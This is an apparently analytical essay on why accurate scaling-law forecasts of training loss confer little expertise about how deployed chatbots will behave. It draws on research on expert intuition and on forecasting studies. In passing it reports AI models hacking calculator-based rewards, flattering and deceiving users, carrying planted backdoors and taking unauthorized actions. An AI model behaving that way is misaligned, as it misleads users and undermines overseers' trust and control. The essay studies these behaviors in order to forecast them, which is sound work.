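Marin had a milder version of this problem when it scaled an 8-billion-parameter recipe up to 32 billion. Marin reports that the recipe mostly worked, but the loss became unstable after 70,000 to 80,000 training steps and the team had to change the recipe partway through. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the loss then returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens. Near the end, the team lowered the learning rate and switched to higher-quality text. The training loss shifted again, this time because of how the software shuffled the data, and one of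 the new datasets turned out to be contaminated. The team fixed both problems and repeated the final stage. They could not have predicted either problem from the smooth loss curve of an earlier model.

Changing the mix of text has a more systematic effect. *InfoLaw* (2026) found that a traditional scaling law predicted losses that were too low at high compute, and that developers have to fit it again for each new mix. Many researchers train all their test models with the same number of tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes it very hard to separate the effect of model size from the effect of data. A law fitted this way may work well until the developer chooses a different ratio, even if the mix of text stays the same.

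### Whether the questions about behavior are too vague

One objection is that behavior seems unpredictable only because people ask vague questions about it. Loss has an exact definition, but nobody can score a forecast that a model will be "honest". The experiments on reward models and poisoning support this objection, because in both, researchers replaced a general worry with a measurable quantity and found a regular pattern.

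But forecasts of behavior can be very inaccurate even when the question is precise. Williams and colleagues forecast exact rates under fixed grading instructions but underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Entrants in the contest on how training one trait affects others also had to predict specific numbers, and the best entry scored less than half the maximum.

Asking a precise question allowed OpenAI to find the fault in the replay software that caused most of the calculator-hacking error. This supports the objection, but even without such faults the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, which is still a large error. The rates also drift after release, which more precise wording can't prevent.

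Gao and Souly got regular results because they controlled the judge, the trigger and the training recipe. Marin had similar control over the Delphi models. The order from loss to behavior therefore depends more on how much of the situation researchers can hold fixed than on what they are measuring. A forecast of a planted backdoor in a controlled experiment can be more accurate than a loss forecast for a new recipe. For released chatbots the usual order should mostly hold, because a developer can hold its training recipe fixed but not its users.

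## When an expert's intuition can be trusted

Researchers have no formula for predicting how a new chatbot will treat its users or when AI will be able to do a particular job, so they rely on judgment. Psychologists have studied when this kind of judgment deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how professionals' intuitions go wrong, and Gary Klein spent much of his studying professionals whose intuitions work. They expected to disagree on many issues, but when they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed.

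### Reliable cues and a chance to learn them

Klein had studied firefighting commanders. They usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they saw a problem. Other researchers studied neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but couldn't explain how they knew. When the researchers asked about particular cases, they found real warning signs, some of which hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature.

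Kahneman's formative experience was with intuition that failed. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

Kahneman and Klein explain both cases by treating intuition as recognition. Something in the situation reminds an expert of earlier cases, and the memory supplies the answer. This works only if two conditions hold:

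- The environment has high validity, meaning that the cues available to the expert are reliably tied to the outcome.
- The expert has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that comes quickly and is clear.

A fire commander can learn to recognize when a building is about to collapse, because a burning building usually shows signs beforehand and an experienced commander has seen many fires. But a trader can't learn to predict a share's price from public information, because the price already reflects that information. Kahneman and Klein group long-term political forecasting with predicting share prices. Philip Tetlock studied experts' political forecasts for 15 years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

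An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they reliably find the better bets. A single right or wrong forecast therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster has skill.

An expert's confidence is also a poor guide. People feel sure when their evidence is consistent, even if it is weak, so several weak signs that repeat each other can be very convincing. A mistaken intuition feels the same as a correct one. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by how regular the environment is and how the expert learned about it, rather than by how sure the expert sounds.

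Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that a clear consensus has existed since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specific conditions. Meeting those conditions doesn't guarantee skill. Baseball scouts watch many players and can see how their careers turn out, but Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that scouts were swayed by players' looks and overlooked things that mattered more.

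### Skill at some tasks and not others

Professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to judge whether a company will do well but not whether its shares are underpriced.

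This pattern arises partly because analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on long-term ones is late, rare and hard to interpret. Their success with short-term judgments can make them overconfident about long-term ones. Kahneman and Klein think that people in most professions are skilled at some judgments and not at others.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that psychologists had disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds. Decision researchers mostly studied experts who judge behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers mostly studied experts in unchanging subjects, such as physicists. Shanteau found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts.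 Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

He then looked for features that separated the two groups. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, combine his findings with later work:

| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| The subject stays the same | The subject changes |
| They judge things | They judge behavior |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
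| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People accept some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| They can break the problem into parts | They can't break it into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

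Forecasting the loss of a larger model trained with the same recipe fits the left column almost perfectly. The text also stays the same, developers train many similar models, and the standard formula splits the loss into a floor, a term for model size and a term for data. Forecasting how a new chatbot will behave fits the right column on most rows.

Feedback can also be misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked if feedback is absent or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) gives his example of a kind environment, meteorology, where forecasters have good information and can develop accurate intuitions. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of a wicked one, in which an early 20th-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by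 feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

### How the three targets compare

The table below applies both conditions to loss, capabilities and behavior after release. The entries are estimates based on how developers train, test and release models, rather than on a count of the feedback researchers receive.

| | Training loss | Capabilities | Deployed behavior |
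|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes a researcher can learn from | Dozens or hundreds of small training runs | Dozens of test scores per model, but only a few new leading models a year | Millions of conversations a day, but only a few releases a year |
| How soon they arrive | Usually hours or days for a small run | Days for a finished model, a year or more for a forecast about future ones | Days for common behaviors, months or never for rare ones |
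| How clear they are | One exact number | A score that depends on the harness and the scoring rules | A rate that depends on the grader, with many failures unnoticed |
| Whether lessons carry over to the next model | Yes, if the recipe stays the same | Partly, since general ability carries over better than particular strengths | Weakly, since new training can bring new behaviors |
| Validity | High | Moderate | Low for a new model, higher for a familiar one |

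Expert intuition has the most mixed record on capabilities. A researcher who tests models every week gets quick feedback about current models but much slower feedback about predictions for next year's. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from grind, meaning lots of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight, and they think people are quite good at predicting grind. Training a larger model with a known method is mostly grind, whereas Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark came largely from a change in training that forecasters hadn't allowed for.

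Researchers also don't learn much from forecasts they never wrote down, because after a model solves a problem, it is easy for them to believe they expected it all along.

### Formulas for the loss

Going by the loss column, researchers should have excellent intuitions about loss. Accurate loss forecasts are weak evidence that they do, because the forecasts come from formulas. According to Kahneman and Klein, a good formula needs the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a set of similar cases, enough at stake to justify the effort, and little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. A scaling law for one training recipe meets all of these requirements, but it fails the last one if the developer changes the recipe.

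Experience with large models also didn't show developers that Kaplan's advice was making their models too big. They learned the exact loss of each model they trained, but not the loss they would have gotten by using the same compute on a smaller model and more text.

Researchers probably have skilled intuitions about closely related matters, such as whether a sudden spike in the loss will go away by itself, because people who run training jobs see many such spikes and soon find out what happens. This is an inference from their working conditions, and it would be worth testing.

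Formulas also tend to predict better than experts where the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical predictions. The mechanical predictions were better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts were better in 8. Unlike people, a formula uses weak cues the same way every time. In a 1970 study, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, and the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

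When Chen and colleagues tried to predict misalignment from training data, a simple regression gave much better probabilities than GPT-5.6 Sol did from the same signals. For questions about behavior where the available cues are weak predictors, a modestly accurate formula may therefore be more useful than an experienced researcher's impression.

### Millions of conversations a day

Staff at a company that runs a popular chatbot might develop excellent intuitions about what the current model will do in the next conversation, since each conversation is an outcome and they see far more outcomes than a nurse or fire commander ever will. But each release provides only one outcome for predicting how often the next model will deceive users. Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts on only three releases, even though they had over a million conversations.

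A chess player who played thousands of games while the rules changed every few months could become very good under each set of rules, and some of the skill would carry over. Similarly, experience with one chatbot helps researchers predict the next when the two behave alike, as GPT-5.4 and its predecessor did in many categories, but it doesn't help with behaviors that the old model never showed.

People who know one model well may still be good at noticing that a new version is different. Kahneman and Klein count recognizing an unusual case as a sign of real expertise, even if the expert doesn't yet know what is wrong. The testers who felt uneasy about OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o are an example. But this is one case, and people may have forgotten the times when testers felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble.

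Feedback on behavior can also be wicked. With that update, OpenAI trained the model partly to please users and then took users' approval as a good sign. Such a check can confirm a bad decision, much as the physician's examinations confirmed his diagnoses. Feedback can also mislead when failures are rare, because each day without one makes the people who released the model more confident.

Developers can make this environment kinder. In the essay *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, the engineer Brooker (2019) applies Hogarth's idea to technical systems and argues that engineers should build kind ones. OpenAI's replays are a step in that direction because they give the company clear feedback when a forecast fails, as its forecast for calculator hacking did.

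### Whether researchers can pick the better idea

AI researchers often have to guess which of two methods will work better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of ideas that a single conference paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, and counted the idea that did better on more benchmarks as the winner. They then asked 25 language model researchers to predict the winners of 45 pairs from summaries that left out the results. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it.

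The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as flipping a coin. The sample is small, so the researchers might still have some skill, but probably not much. Their agreement with each other is weak evidence of a shared understanding of the field. On average, a researcher agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people flipping coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time, because the majority includes each person's own vote.

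Wen and colleagues also calculated what they call a ceiling for human performance by keeping only the best researcher on each of five topics. These researchers got 60% right, which is also weak evidence of skill because Wen and colleagues chose them by their scores on the same 45 pairs. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69% right on average.

GPT-4.1 did better than the researchers after Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners and let it search older papers. It got 64.4% of the researchers' 45 pairs right, and 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Before fine-tuning, it scored 51.9% on the full set with the same search tool.

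This result helps to separate the two conditions. If the system's accuracy is real, the descriptions of ideas contain valid cues that the researchers had not learned. That wouldn't be surprising, because most researchers probably see fewer than 6,000 comparisons with clear winners in a career. Researchers also tended to be misled by mathematically complex ideas that didn't work, so they may have learned to rely on complexity, which is a poor cue.

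But the system may have used a quirk in how papers describe winning ideas. Wen and colleagues looked for 289 such shortcuts, though they acknowledge that they can't rule out others. On the pairs where a shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy averaged 68.5%, lower but still well above chance. They also tried 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, and the system got 63.6% right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models can also learn the task and match or beat leading ones. However, it covers only language processing and takes its results from public leaderboards that may contain errors.

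The test may underestimate researchers. They judged other people's ideas from short summaries, and Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset. Conference papers also leave out most ideas that researchers dismissed as hopeless and never tried. Researchers may be good at ruling those out but unable to choose between two plausible ones.

### Predicting how much AI helps programmers

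*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 programmers, who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Before the random choice, the programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Experts in economics and machine learning read a detailed description of the study and forecast AI's overall effect.

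| Forecast or estimate | Change in time when programmers could use AI | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts | 39% less | 58 points |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less | 57 points |
| Programmers, before the tasks | 24% less | 43 points |
| Programmers, after the study | 20% less | 39 points |
| No effect | 0% | 19 points |
| Measured result | 19% more | |

Every group's forecast was less accurate than a forecast of no effect would have been, and the machine learning experts had no real advantage over the economists. The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect is wide, from 2% to 39% more time, but even if the true figure was 2%, the machine learning experts were off by 40 percentage points.

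The most informative error is that programmers who had just finished their tasks thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. They knew their projects very well, but their experience didn't include a fair comparison. Each programmer did about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, roughly half with AI, and never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. The developers who followed Kaplan's advice also lacked a fair comparison.

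Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that the slowdown applies to other programmers or later tools. They found evidence that five features of the setting contributed to it, and several were specific to the kind of project they studied.

METR (2026) then reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. In it, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The original programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because some programmers declined to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also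 cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, and that programmers were likely getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. That doesn't make the experts' forecasts right, because those were about early-2025 tools. But anyone who corrected their intuition after reading the first trial would have needed to correct it again within about a year, using much weaker evidence.

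### AI experts and superforecasters

People who know AI well might still forecast better than people who don't. Doubts about this often start from Armstrong and Sotala's paper, which examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces that conclusion to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. Their argument from the list of task features doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. They judged that this kind of prediction had only one clearly favorable feature, which was that people expect and allow errors.

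Experts may be able to rank areas of AI fairly well by how fast they will progress without being able to say when AI will reach a particular level in any of them. Levermore (2023) compared a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers with what had happened since. Text generation and coding had progressed faster than the researchers predicted, and game playing and robotics more slowly. Levermore still thought the results were slight evidence that the researchers could tell which areas would progress fastest.

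The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a more direct comparison of experts and superforecasters. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months, with several rounds of discussion. On the four AI questions that the Forecasting Research Institute scored, the experts had given 2.2 to 3.7 times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters had.

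However, the four questions aren't independent tests, because progress was fast on all of them and anyone who expected more from AI would have done better on each. The experts were also the more optimistic group about carbon removal, but their forecasts there were less accurate, so their lead on AI may partly reflect optimism about technology.

Superforecasters have had many of their forecasts scored, but mostly on subjects other than AI. AI experts know which cues might matter, but few of them have had enough forecasts scored to learn which ones do.

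## Whether success with scaling laws supports claims about safety

Few AI experts have a scored record of forecasting how models behave, but several have a good record on scaling. It is tempting to trust the same people about safety. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. These researchers correctly forecast what would happen as developers trained larger models on more text.
2. Getting that right shows good judgment about AI.
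3. People with good judgment about AI are more likely than others to be right about how future models will behave.
4. So these researchers' views on safety deserve extra weight.

People rarely state the whole argument. A researcher mentions having been right about scaling, and listeners fill in the rest.

### Who has a record to point to

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team before he founded an investment firm. His essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) describes a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, whom others had called crazy. He writes that they correctly predicted the advances of the previous few years because they "trusted the trendlines", but he leaves open whether they will be right about the next few. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed "Trust the trendlines" as its first takeaway.

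In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay warning about AI's risks (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He writes that he and his co-founders were "among the first to document and track" scaling laws. He worries about AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". His work on scaling laws is relevant to whether a model that capable will arrive, but much less relevant to how it would tend to behave.

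Jan Leike expected alignment, making AI systems act as people intend, to be manageable. In 2023, while leading OpenAI's alignment work, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the plan was "pretty likely going to work". One of his reasons was that judging work is often easier than producing it, so people could use AI to do alignment research and check the results. Readers can assess that argument without knowing whether Leike was right about scaling. Some evidence counts against it, since Gupta and colleagues found that judges can disagree widely about which answers are misaligned.

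Others expect disaster, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. He said in a 2023 interview that "Alignment will not be solved in a few years." Luisa Rodriguez introduced her September 2025 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, by warning that "We haven't solved alignment" and that there may be only a few years left to do it.

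Amodei, Aschenbrenner, Leike and Kokotajlo have all worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo also has a record of graded forecasts of the pace of AI progress, which many optimists lack. If forecasting progress well made someone an authority on safety, that would support Kokotajlo's alarm as much as Leike's optimism.

### Insiders who don't draw the conclusion

Amodei has described how GPT-3 surprised OpenAI when he was its vice president of research. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a press report of a talk in which he said that OpenAI found unexpected abilities during training, such as speaking Italian and writing Python. The company learned from a user's tweet that the model could also build websites in JavaScript. Amodei said that developers may not find some of a model's abilities until they release it "to a million people".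 He worried that he could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

Amodei had worked on the 2020 scaling laws, so he understood GPT-3's loss about as well as anyone. His remark is about abilities, which should be easier to predict than tendencies. Developers now test for hacking skills before release, so the remark probably applies less to current models than to GPT-3. But it is still good evidence that someone can predict a model's loss without knowing what the model can do.

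Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the work on the 2020 scaling laws, took the same view. They and Amodei contributed to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, which contrasts a model's predictable loss with its unpredictable abilities and outputs. The people with the strongest claim to have been right about scaling have therefore said in print that they can't use it to predict what a model will be able to do or what it will output.

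Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, makes a similar distinction in Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior*. He expects the loss to keep falling for the next generations of models but objects to forecasts of how the improvement will affect the world, writing, "I am far more worried about the storytelling than the math."

In his own example, a task takes 1,000 steps and every step has to succeed. Raising a model's reliability on each step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises its chance of finishing from 36.8% to 90%. The same calculation applies whether the task is fixing a server or breaking into one, and it doesn't predict which the model will attempt.

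### What they got right about scaling

"They forecast scaling correctly" runs together several predictions that deserve different amounts of credit.

The forecast of a larger model's loss seems the most impressive. In *Experts*, a philosopher's account of how laypeople can choose between rival experts, Goldman (2001) points out that a correct answer is stronger evidence of expertise when there were many possible answers. A loss forecast that comes within 0.2%, as Marin's did, is hardly ever a lucky guess. But most of that accuracy comes from the fitted curve, and another competent team with the same small models would have reached nearly the same number.

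Predicting that larger models would keep getting more useful took more judgment, because in 2019 no formula supported it. But it was also much closer to a yes-or-no question, and everyone who said yes turned out to be right, including people who would have been optimistic about any technology. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that the prediction that errors will fall as a power law can be proved wrong, but the prediction that new abilities will emerge can't, because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. This seems a little harsh on the early believers, because if GPT-3 had only been a better autocomplete, most people would have said they had been wrong.

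"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) forecast loss well but advised developers to make models too big for their training data. Since good loss forecasts didn't prevent a mistake about scaling itself, they can't offer much protection against mistakes about how a chatbot will treat its users.

### Judging experts by their record

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each one, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record. He thinks past record may be the best of these.

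Goldman argues that laypeople can check some of an expert's answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves, because some claims become easy to check later. In 2001, only an astronomer could know whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. On the day, anyone there will be able to tell. An astronomer who gets many such predictions right must have knowledge that other people lack.

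Forecasts of benchmark scores can work like this because the results are usually public. Loss forecasts can too, if the developer publishes enough detail for others to check them. Forecasts of behavior often can't. For example, only OpenAI can read the conversations that would show how often ChatGPT deceives its users, so outsiders know little more about this after the release than before.

Goldman also argues that a good record shows expertise only in the domain where the person earned it. An astronomer's record of predicting eclipses is no reason to believe her about earthquakes. Success with scaling laws therefore supports claims about safety only if predicting a model's loss and predicting its behavior belong to the same domain.

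### Whether the skill carries over

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) calls experts "trespassers" when they pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne thinks expertise requires enough evidence about a field's questions and enough skill to interpret it. Some questions need evidence or skill from several fields, and he thinks experts constantly trespass on these without noticing. How a new chatbot will affect people is such a question, since it involves psychology, computer security and the businesses that deploy the chatbot as well as machine learning.

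Experts who make judgments outside their field often defend themselves by claiming that their skills transfer. Ballantyne tests this claim against research on learning. In an experiment first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, boys shot a BB gun at an underwater target, which wasn't where it appeared to be because water bends light. Boys who had first learned about this effect adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. Their knowledge transferred, but the new task was almost the same as the old one.

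Transfer gets weaker as the new task becomes less familiar. When a researcher asked people to reconstruct a battle of the American Revolution from conflicting documents, specialists in American history did best, other historians came next and high school students did worst. People can also transfer a skill to a problem where it doesn't apply. In another study, students read that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and had to give the captain's age, and about three-quarters gave a number.

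Ballantyne allows more confidence when an expert knows that two problems share a deep structure. A boy who has learned how water bends light can expect to aim well at underwater targets at any depth, but not at targets in another liquid. Similarly, a scaling law can be expected to hold for a fixed training recipe and an average over ordinary text. Predicting behavior is sometimes similar enough for that confidence to carry over, as when Gao and colleagues measured how training against an imperfect judge makes replies worse, but predicting behavior after release usually isn't.

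The fitted formula is the clearest example of something that doesn't transfer to safety. Hoffmann's equation uses the numbers of parameters and training tokens to predict loss, not how often a model flatters users. Gao and colleagues had to find a new formula with different variables for their problem.

Scaling-law researchers fit a curve on small cases and test it on larger ones, and this method has carried over to predicting model behavior. Writing a forecast down before seeing the result and comparing it with a naive baseline can carry over too. Researchers applied these methods to behavior in OpenAI's deployment simulation. But a researcher who is asked on a podcast whether alignment will go well is usually giving an impression rather than a forecast made this way.

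Employees of AI companies have an advantage because they see unreleased models, training data and reports of incidents that may never become public. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was off about the flattering version of GPT-4o before its users did. But this inside knowledge is mostly about current models, goes out of date with each release, and can't easily be checked by outsiders.

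An early and correct bet on scale is some evidence of good judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people who judge AI progress well bet on scale, as did 20% of people who judge it badly. If a researcher had a 50% chance of being a good judge of progress, learning that they made the bet should raise it to 75%. Now suppose that 40% of good judges of progress are also good judges of model behavior, compared with 30% of bad ones. The chance that the researcher judges behavior well then rises only from 35% to 37.5%. If the skills were more closely linked, at 80% compared with 30%, it would rise from 55% to 67.5%. The size of the increase depends mostly on how closely the skills are linked, and the success of the bet is no evidence about that.

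The limited evidence suggests that predictive skill in this field is narrow. When Wen and colleagues asked language model researchers which of two research ideas had worked better, the majority vote was right about half the time, even though those questions were far closer to the researchers' daily work than questions about how a future model will behave.

Ballantyne's critics think he is too strict. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that people outside a field have the relevant skills and evidence more often than philosophers have recognized. They add that such a person must also know how and to whom to defer. This is hard for anybody forecasting AI behavior, because no group has a long record of doing it well. Pauling could have listened to cancer doctors, but a machine learning researcher with opinions about future models has no equivalent group to consult, so the sensible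 response is to be less confident. Ballantyne accepts that people may investigate questions outside their field, but he objects to their holding confident opinions about them.

### Why this doesn't favor the critics

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an intuition apply to the laboratories' critics as well as to their researchers. Critics outside the companies usually get less feedback on how models behave, because they see fewer conversations and get access to models later, so it would be a mistake to discount the researchers and believe the critics instead. The AI safety researchers whom Betley and colleagues surveyed were highly surprised by emergent misalignment, although their field exists to anticipate such failures.

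Yudkowsky's prediction that nobody would solve alignment within a few years has held up so far. He deserves only a little credit for it, because he was predicting that the situation would stay the same.

Interests can distort judgment on both sides. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. People who own shares in an AI company have a reason to believe that its models will behave well. Critics may have careers, donors and years of public warnings to protect. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more trust. Amodei's remark about GPT-3 may be one, though saying that your product has undiscovered abilities barely goes against your interest.

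Counting heads doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose that one expert, X, believes a claim and a second, Y, agrees. Goldman shows that the value of Y's agreement depends on this ratio:

P(Y agrees, if X believes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, if X believes the claim and it is false)

If Y would agree with X 80% of the time whether X's claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. If Y would agree 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% when it is false, Y's agreement doubles the odds that it is true. The ratio may be close to 1 for colleagues who share an office, or for critics who learned their arguments from the same few writers, so agreement among a hundred of them might be only slightly stronger evidence than the opinion of one.

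Success with scaling laws affects the safety debate in one way, because the danger depends partly on how capable models become. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 40% chance that extremely capable AI will exist by 2030, and a 10% chance that it would be badly misaligned if it did. The chance of both is 4%. If a forecaster with an excellent record on progress persuades them to raise the 40% to 80%, the chance of both doubles to 8%. They should now worry more, but they still need separate evidence for the 10%, because the forecaster's record on progress doesn't show how such an AI would behave.

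### Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the claims about scaling themselves. They argued that people had misread the scaling laws, which describe how well a model predicts the next word, while users care about abilities. Their main claims have fared differently since then:

| Claim in 2024 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
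| No law determines which abilities will appear as models grow | Still true of many single abilities, but averages over many tests have followed fairly steady trends |
| Extending the trend is baseless speculation | Extending Epoch AI's trend would have forecast its index for September 2026 almost exactly |
| Language models tend to do poorly on tests of learning unfamiliar tasks | GPT-6 Astra did well on unpublished puzzle games, especially with its developer's memory features |
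| Developers may be close to the limit of good training data | Scores kept rising, with more of the gains coming from post-training |
| There is virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to artificial general intelligence | Untested, because developers changed their methods as well as the scale |

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling might remain, or that scaling might already be over. This is almost impossible to score, and it isn't quite a forecast that progress would stall. Anyone who read it that way would have predicted badly. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that next-word prediction was only part of how models improve, since later gains depended heavily on reinforcement learning.

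Several months later, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor discussed press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. They noted that many insiders had changed their minds about scaling, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Some of the people with the best records of predicting the effects of scale were therefore unsure how much further scaling would go, at a time when Epoch AI's index was rising faster than before.

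Two of their points have survived. One is that a trendline doesn't show when it will end. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s because manufacturers decided that further increases weren't worth the cost, and airplanes stopped getting faster in the 1970s for similar reasons. Two more years on trend don't answer this objection, because the trend would look the same until it stopped. Companies could also stop for safety reasons, as OpenAI did when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

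They also claimed that AI researchers have been terrible at predicting how far the current approach will go, what will come next and what it will mean for safety. This is now too harsh for average scores, which people can extrapolate over a year or so. But the record on behavior since 2024, from emergent misalignment to the break-in at Hugging Face, mostly supports them, because people can't extrapolate models' tendencies in the same way.

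### How to earn trust about behavior

Ballantyne imagines a classically trained pianist who claims he can play bebop without having studied jazz. The sensible reply is to ask him to play. The equivalent test for someone who claims to understand how models will behave is to publish forecasts before a release and have them scored afterwards.

A forecast of a model's behavior after release has to name the product, the behavior, the grading instructions and the period, and give a number with a range. For example, a researcher might predict that between 5 and 20 of every 100,000 ordinary chat replies in the first month will include a false claim that the model searched the web. The forecaster should do this for every major release, including uneventful ones, and scorers should compare the results with the previous model's rates. Otherwise a forecaster could look skilled by predicting that little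 will change.

Marin registered its forecast of the largest Delphi model's loss in advance. OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-5.4's behavior come close to this, since the researchers fixed them before looking at the real rates. But OpenAI also ran the graders and held the conversations, so outsiders have to trust its score. An independent group with access to the logs could make such a forecast more like Goldman's eclipse, which anyone can check on the day.

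When two people strongly disagree, it might not take many predictions to show whose forecasts are more accurate. Suppose an optimist gives each major release a 5% chance of a serious unauthorized action within three months, and a pessimist gives it 30%. If ten releases pass without such an action, the evidence favors the optimist by about 21 to 1. If three of the ten lead to one, it favors the pessimist by about 25 to 1. These odds assume that the releases are independent and that somebody notices and reports every incident.

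The same method hardly works for catastrophes. If the optimist puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 per release and the pessimist at 1 in 100, ten releases without a disaster favor the optimist by only 1.1 to 1. Both would have to forecast common events that their views imply, such as how often agents exceed their permissions or whether safety training still works after a company adds new tools. These events are more closely related to disasters than training loss is, but a good record of forecasting them would still have to carry over to disasters that nobody has seen. People who expect the same rates of everyday misbehavior could still disagree completely about disasters.
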